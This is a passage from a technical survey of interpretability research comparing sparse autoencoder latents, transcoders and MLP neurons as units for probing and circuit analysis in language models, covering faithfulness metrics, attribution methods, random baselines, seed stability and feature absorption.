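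If latents correspond to meaningful properties, they should also help detect those properties in text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 data sets. Each data set had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

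For each text, they took the residual stream vector at the last token and computed its SAE code. They trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the whole residual stream vector. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

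Kantamneni and colleagues selected the best probe for each data set on separate validation data, because selecting on the test data would favour whichever method had more attempts. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test texts that differed from the training texts.

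An earlier study reported a small advantage for latents when it combined activations from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on the last token's latents beat the baselines on only 2.2% of data sets. Taking each latent's highest activation across the text raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all tokens.

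The baselines could use every coordinate of the vector. The SAE computes its latents from that same vector, so the latents can't contain information that the vector lacks. A probe on the whole vector can succeed even if no single coordinate has a clear meaning, so these results don't mean that neurons are easier to describe. A test of neurons against latents would restrict both to the same small number of units. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study, by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in which SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts in GPT-2 small.

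Their probes show that plausible descriptions of latents can be wrong. One latent detected references to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the latent was specific to one language.

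## How many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it relies on a unit for a particular prediction, since a description of what activates the unit doesn't show this. Interventions also give a third way to count units, by how many the model needs to produce a chosen behaviour.

The number of units needed to reproduce a behaviour can be higher or lower than L0, the number of active units. Suppose the behaviour is choosing "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every sentence adds to L0 but can't account for the choice. A neuron with an activation of 0 after singular subjects and 4 after plural ones can help account for it, even on singular sentences, where the neuron isn't included in L0.

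### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually test a circuit by mean ablation, which means running the model with the activation of each unit outside the circuit replaced by its average over a data set. If half of the sentences are plural, this sets the second neuron above to 2, while the first stays at 5. Mean ablation has no effect on units that never vary, so a circuit can leave them out.

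The test also needs a metric m for the behaviour. For verbs, this can be the model's score for the correct form minus its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(model) − m(∅))

where m(circuit) is the average of the metric with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the average with all units ablated. If the circuit scores 3.3, the whole model 4 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

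Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Despite the name, the best value is 0, because once a complete circuit is removed, the rest of the model should be unable to produce the behaviour. A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to choose the right verb, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron is enough by itself.

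### The case for latents on Pythia-70M

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared circuits made of SAE latents with circuits made of neurons. They used four kinds of sentence in which Pythia-70M has to match a verb to its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes (latents at particular token positions, plus some error terms) explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Ablating a few nodes of the latent circuits eliminated the model's performance, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds.

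Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their SAEs reconstructed the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and their neurons were the coordinates of these vectors. The architecture doesn't privilege any basis for these vectors, so they compared SAE latents with largely arbitrary axes.

Error nodes also helped the latent circuits. An SAE leaves part of each vector unexplained, here 1% to 15% of the variance, and the circuit could include the whole unexplained vector as one node. Such a node contains 512 numbers but adds only 1 to the count. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this was unfair to neurons and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced the performance any circuit could reach. The circuit they examined by hand, for sentences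 with a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, as Shi and colleagues also note.

The latents were still useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. On balanced data, it identified the profession with 61.9% accuracy. They examined the 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and removed them, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. They could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they used labelled data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

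### Two ways to estimate a unit's importance

Testing every unit separately would require running the model once per unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at every token position. Researchers therefore estimate all the units' effects together and put the highest-scoring units into the circuit.

Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients:

1. Take two sentences that differ in the number of the subject, and record a unit's activation v on the original sentence and v′ on the other.
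2. Move the activation from v′ to v in equal steps. At each step, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with the activation.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by v − v′.

Suppose m = max(0, v − 2), and the activation v is 0 on the other sentence and 4 on the original. The true effect of the change is 2. With ten steps, at v = 0.4, 0.8, ..., 4, the gradient is 0 for the first five and 1 for the last five. The average is ½, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct effect of 2. Attribution patching, an older method that needs less compute, uses only the gradient on the original sentence, so it would give 1 × 4 = 4, twice the true effect.

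Integrated gradients need a separate backward pass through the model for each step, and Arora and colleagues cite evidence that the results are noisy in deep models. They used relevance patching (RelP) instead, which they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. It works like this:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the activations.
2. Treat some quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the original sentence. These are the attention weights, the denominators in the normalisation layers and the factor σ(z) in the Swish function z·σ(z).
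3. Halve the gradient wherever a gated block multiplies two values together.
4. Compute the gradient of m in one backward pass and multiply it by v − v′.

The Swish function, zσ(z), shows why holding a factor constant can help. At z = −1.28 its value is about −0.28, but its curve is flat, so the ordinary gradient is 0 and none of the output is attributed to the input. With σ(z) held at 0.22, the gradient is 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives −0.28. The halving prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2, each factor times its gradient is 6, so without halving the attributions would add up to 12, twice the actual product.

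These rules keep the total score the same from layer to layer, but they don't guarantee that each unit gets the right share. For example, RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so a unit gets no credit for changing where the model attends. Such errors can't inflate the reported faithfulness, because Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose units and tested the circuits in the original model.

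Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of actually replacing activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, on a task about identifying the recipient in a sentence, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. But RelP did no better than attribution patching on Llama 3.1 when Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark where circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Both methods had an average error of 0.08.

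The attribution method affects how sparse a basis appears. Suppose three units out of 1,000 produce a behaviour. If the attribution scores are accurate, those units rank first and the circuit has three units. If noise moves one of them to rank 150, the circuit must include 150 units to contain all three. The reported size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and a basis can look dense because the scores are less accurate in it.

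### About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues repeated the verb test on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four sentence types, they chose units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They counted the same unit at two token positions as two nodes. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each had eight times as many latents as its input had dimensions.

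In the first comparison, which used integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents.

The comparison between MLP activations and MLP outputs is unusually well controlled because only the units available to the circuit differ. The intact model is the same in both cases. The fully ablated model is also the same, because the down-projection is linear and so the average MLP output is the down-projection of the average activations. A circuit of activations can keep one neuron's contribution with a single node, whereas a circuit of outputs has to keep every coordinate, out of 4,096, to which that neuron contributes substantially.

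When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs on the MLP outputs. A six-token sentence has about 2.75 million neuron nodes, so 200 is roughly 0.007% of them.

RelP alone doesn't explain the result, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already used it to repeat the comparison on Pythia-70M:

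| Experiment | Model | "Neurons" | Attribution | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Coordinates of block outputs and residual stream | Integrated gradients | About 1,500 for half of performance |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | As above | RelP | About 1,500 for half of performance |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations | RelP | About 200 for nearly all |

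The table compares different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the vector, but the hundredfold difference within Llama does. The choice of vector mattered more than the attribution method.

MLP activations also gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues chose units from single sentences without a matching pair, and when they ablated units to zero instead of the mean. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, MLP activations again needed about 100 times fewer units than MLP outputs, and nearly as few as SAEs. Widening the SAEs for the smaller model from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference.

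The 200 neurons don't perform the task alone, because the attention blocks keep running in tests on MLP units. Faithfulness therefore measures only how much of the MLP blocks' contribution the circuit preserves. The links between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to follow.

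### From Dallas to Austin

A low count is most useful if people can understand the units. Arora and colleagues examined this by asking the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had previously traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned units.

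For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They then used the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues to pick 23 with especially meaningful labels, which they sorted into six clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
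|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when a state capital should follow |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Multiplying a cluster's activations by a fixed number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six clusters, the exception being "State". When the "Texas" cluster was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "Say a capital" cluster could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions in the data set.

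These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons influence the answer as their labels suggest, but they don't show that 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer or that the other 234 have similarly clear roles. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, raises the same concern about selection by hand. Most neurons in that study looked dense and polysemantic, but changing the 100 with the highest estimated influence shifted the target token's score by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. So a few neurons can have large effects even if most others are hard to interpret.

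*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to group units by concept for 100 similar questions about state capitals. The model grouped 60.2% of the learned units but only 21.6% of the neurons. On a question about Burlington, it found a group for Vermont among the learned units but not among the neurons. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included about 150 neurons per question but only 45 learned units, so that the number of grouped units would be similar (32 neurons and 27 learned units). Still, a reader of such a neuron circuit has to deal with more than 100 neurons that belong to no clear concept.

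Arora and colleagues agree that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In *ADAG* (2026), they replaced manual selection with a pipeline that automatically clusters the neurons and describes each cluster.

### Are neurons as sparse a basis as SAEs?

Arora and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that, on the tasks they tested, a circuit needs about as few MLP neurons as latents from the available SAEs. This is narrower than their stated main result, which is that MLP neurons are in general as sparse a basis as SAEs.

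Those SAEs reconstructed the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, not the MLP activations, so the experiment compares neurons with dictionaries for other vectors. A wide enough dictionary for the activations could always match the neurons, as it can for L0, so the result sets no limit on what a better dictionary could achieve. But it undermines the earlier argument that circuits made of neurons must be many times larger than circuits made of dictionary features.

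The verb sentences are also a favourable test, because those of each type follow one template and the model only has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation preserves everything that stays the same across sentences, including whatever makes the model predict a verb. The 200 neurons therefore account only for the choice between two verb forms in a familiar setting, and a less uniform behaviour could require many more.

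A small circuit can include polysemantic neurons. If a data set contains only one of the properties a polysemantic neuron responds to, the neuron behaves exactly like a monosemantic one on that data, and ablation can't distinguish the two. A circuit's faithfulness on a narrow data set is therefore no evidence of what its neurons do on other data.

Some neurons in the verb circuits have several meanings. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the subject activates negatively on English plural subjects. Its positive activations are less consistent, but tend to occur on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The highest-scoring neuron at the last token activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Treating positive and negative activations as separate units would make both neurons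 easier to interpret, but would double the number of units available.

### Neurons or transcoders

Neurons have advantages over learned dictionaries even if their circuits are larger. They add no reconstruction error, so a circuit doesn't need nodes for whatever a dictionary missed. They also need no extra training, which makes it practical to trace circuits repeatedly while a model is still learning. Learned dictionaries have other problems, such as splitting one property among several latents. Arora and colleagues conclude that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons first.

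In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue for learned units. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An ordinary transcoder imitates only a single MLP block.

The main argument given for cross-layer transcoders is that they produce circuits that are easier to follow. A model often strengthens the same signal in several consecutive layers, and an ordinary transcoder needs a separate latent for each step. When the model completed an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the circuit from ordinary transcoders had a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer. In another example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and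 3.7 with ordinary ones.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with neurons, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on interpretability and reconstruction. But in that comparison they set all neurons with activations below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the natural test would have kept the gradient-based tracing and replaced only the transcoder latents with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues note that their tracing method can still give useful results with neurons.

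The shorter circuits may be less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. For individual prompts, they add error terms that make the output match exactly, but the circuit can still respond differently from the model when someone changes a unit. One layer after such a change, the effects in the circuit and the model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they differed more in later layers.

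*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model how a sparsity penalty can cause such errors. Suppose a model computes "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in the next. An ordinary transcoder needs a latent for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for "Dallas" that writes "Texas" to the first layer and "Austin" to the second. This reproduces both outputs with half as many active latents, but the circuit no longer shows that the second step depends on the first.

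In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders more directly. They kept only the neurons with the largest activations in each layer, treating positive and negative activations as separate units. This alone worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. When they trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to those of the original model than with transcoders, although the MLP outputs were less accurate.

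This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. But Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the map partly to preserve those predictions, which gives the neurons an advantage over transcoders trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. With this correction, the neuron approach also requires some training. In circuits with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the input's influence on the output than neurons did, while TopK transcoders did not.

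They also found that the two kinds of unit overlap. They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, 37.1% of the latents were neuron features, and these accounted for 82.8% of latent activations. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the units in circuits for 12 of the 13 transcoders they tested. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

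The overlap includes latents that matter for specific behaviours. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched these neurons, and removing those latents' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

They then compared how transcoders and MLP blocks respond to small changes in their input, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In Gemma 3 4B, a whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that resembled neurons scored the same on their own, while the other latents scored only about 0.05. So most of the agreement between the transcoder and the model came from the neuron-like latents, but even the full transcoder matched the model's local behaviour poorly.

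Transcoders represented narrow concepts better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best latent's strongest activation was on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron's almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer. The transcoder had latents specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder when the test included weaker ones. A small circuit of neurons can therefore reproduce a behaviour well even if some of its neurons have a clear meaning only when strongly active.

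## Whether the dictionary's sparsity comes from the network or from the fitting

Experimenters choose an SAE's L0, so a sparse code is weak evidence that the network itself represents anything sparsely. Accurate reconstructions, clear descriptions and successful interventions are better evidence, but only if a dictionary trained on activations with no meaningful structure would fail the same tests.

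This suggests several checks. An SAE should do worse on a network with random weights, and a dictionary of random directions should do worse than a learned one. An SAE trained on artificial data should find the features that generated the data. Two SAEs with different starting weights should learn the same latents. Finally, latents should predict something about the network that the SAE was not trained on.

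### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained models on nonsense, giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

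A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were on the tokens that activated the latent. The scores for trained and randomised models were similar in many settings, while the control was near chance. The trained models' advantage was clearer at the smallest sizes and narrowed in larger models.

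Random networks can do well on this test because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a sparse code. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

If a vector is a sparse combination of the columns of a dictionary D, multiplying it by a matrix W gives a vector with the same sparse code and WD as its dictionary. Since each token has its own embedding, a randomised transformer still produces a recognisable pattern for each token. An SAE can learn a latent for that pattern, and a latent for a single token is very easy to describe.

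Random layers may even add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed two artificial data sets, one built from sparse features and one Gaussian, through an untrained two-layer MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs needed a much less sparse code for the Gaussian data than for the sparse-feature data to explain the same share of the variance. After the MLP, the difference was small. An SAE can therefore find a sparse code that comes from the architecture rather than from training.

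The latents of trained and randomised models did differ in how widely their activity was spread across tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent active only on "the" and 3 bits for one equally active on eight tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while the latents of randomised models remained specific to one or a few tokens. Entropy was also high in the nonsense control, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But a latent with both high entropy and an accurate description must respond to something more general than a particular word.

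Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on their one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Many of the resulting latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretation for them. They concluded from this informal inspection that training creates richer structure than the data alone provides. This finding is compatible with the similar automatic scores in the Pythia experiments, because an accurate description of a single-token latent can score as well on an automatic test as an accurate description of a more abstract property.

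### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads a random direction of the activation vector, and training adjusts only its threshold and its dictionary direction.
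- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

On each test, at least one of these baselines came close to the fully trained SAE. Baselines scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 for the accuracy of descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for another city, such as "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others.

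These figures come from different baselines. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
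| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder is close at detecting concepts but much worse at editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but fail to change the intended one, so 0.554 is a poor score. In layer 19 even the trained SAE scored only 0.512 on editing, so the baselines' similar scores there are not informative.

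The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction r has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely, so the direction can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the direction has practically no chance of being able to reach a given feature exactly, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for these tests. When they raised the required similarity to r to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31, detection with one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

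The baselines still seriously weaken high scores as evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. A description accuracy of 0.90 is much weaker evidence when latents held fairly close to random directions score almost as high. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from an average of 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. The table shows how many of the true directions each type of SAE recovered. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the data on their own.

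| SAE | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three less successful types still explained about 67% of the variance in the first setting and 71% in the second. In the second setting, all four types recovered mainly the most common features.

TopK's near-perfect result shows that an ordinary SAE encoder and decoder can recover these features, so the other types failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where partly random TopK SAEs were again competitive with fully trained ones.

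This test is hard because the data have only 100 dimensions, and by the rule of thumb k log(d/k), recovering 20 active latents out of 3,200 needs about 101. For the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, the rule gives about 980 dimensions, and 2,304 are available. The rule leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests that recovery could be easier in the language model, at least if its features behave like the artificial ones.

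SAEs can fail on easier data too. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested the original ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions. When the features were independent, about eight were present in each vector, for which the rule gives only 28 dimensions. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Across all settings, only 0.42% of features matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.95.

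The codes were also 10 to 28 times too dense. With independent features, an SAE used about 123 of its 256 latents on a typical vector, almost twice as many as the data had dimensions. This count includes every activation above 10⁻⁸, so some latents may have contributed very little. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. An SAE with a sparsity penalty can therefore reconstruct data very well without recovering the features or the number present.

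### Different seeds, different latents

For a language model, researchers can't compare latents with the true features, but they can check whether two SAEs agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

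Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. The overlap was smaller for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents, and it grew with longer training. Some latents found in only one SAE had very accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't show that another SAE would find the same latent.

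In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

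Together, the unstable latents covered similar subspaces in different SAEs, so they were not simply noise. This can happen when many features lie in one plane. An SAE can easily find the plane, but many sets of directions within it may reconstruct the data about equally well, so the starting weights influence which set the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues created data in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the 20 did so only about 25% of the time.

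If GPT-2's unstable latents arise in the same way, their subspace comes from the network and the choice of axes within it comes from the fitting. The evidence for this is less direct in GPT-2 than in the artificial data, because GPT-2's unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably even by chance.

Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although latents could still get high description scores. This is good evidence that many of the stable latents in the trained model depend on what it learned. But it doesn't show that they are the right units, because a method can produce the same error with every seed.

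### Splitting, absorption and the choice of L0

Some systematic differences between dictionaries come from their width. Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 4,096-latent SAE had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. Their 16,384-latent SAE had many more. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for, but it also makes the number of latents for a property depend on the dictionary's width, so that number isn't a count of the network's own features.

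Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a more troublesome effect, which they call feature absorption. Suppose that a network represents both "starts with S" and the word "short". The natural code for "short" has two active latents. An SAE can use just one and still reconstruct the activation perfectly if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and turns off the "starts with S" latent on that word.

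In their toy model, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. Separate latents for the two have a mean L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and absorption reduces it to 0.25. A sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption, and the SAE did learn it. The lower L0 comes entirely from the fitting, since the data are the same in both cases.

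In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", so anyone using it to detect words starting with S would miss "short" without warning. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", and this effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

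Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that a badly chosen L0 can also make an SAE mix features that don't form a hierarchy. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. A occurs alone on 10% of inputs, B alone on 10%, and both together on 10%. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, the correct directions give a mean squared error of 0.1, all from the inputs with both features. Tilting B's latent 32 degrees towards A lowers the error to about 0.038, so training favours the mixed latent.

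They found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. On a graph of reconstruction error against L0, the usual way to compare SAEs, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one whenever L0 is too low.

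Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a suitable L0 for language models by measuring the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions. This average rises when many latents contain parts of the same features, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is more useful for ruling out low values than for choosing an exact one, because in one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

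Choosing L0 by stability would give a different answer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 5% of latents were unstable when 32 were active at a time, and 12% when 80 were. If low values of L0 mix features, as they do in the artificial data, the more reproducible dictionary may be less accurate.

If the experimenter doesn't fix an SAE's L0, it can carry information about the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on their artificial data, the L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. A similar plateau in a language model would be evidence about the network.

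### Latents that are active on many tokens

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, come from the network. The researchers trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the residual stream.

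Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which together represent a quantity that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the text, which can be useful on any token. One pair tracks the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, and ablating it made those predictions more certain. So some of the information in the residual stream is dense, and SAEs represent it densely even though they are trained to be sparse.

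### Effects and matches outside the training data

An SAE trained on MLP activations receives no information about how later parts of the network use them, so Bricken and colleagues checked their latents by measuring their effects on the model's output. The latent for Arabic script made Arabic tokens more likely when it was active, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting them. When they held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the latent's interpretation. The SAE could not have learned these effects from its training data, so they are evidence that the network uses the latents' directions.

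Effects on the model's predictions are weaker evidence that the latents are the network's own units. Any direction in the MLP activations that separates Arabic from other text might also make Arabic tokens more likely. The latent for "short" affects the model's predictions about first letters, but only because the SAE merged two features.

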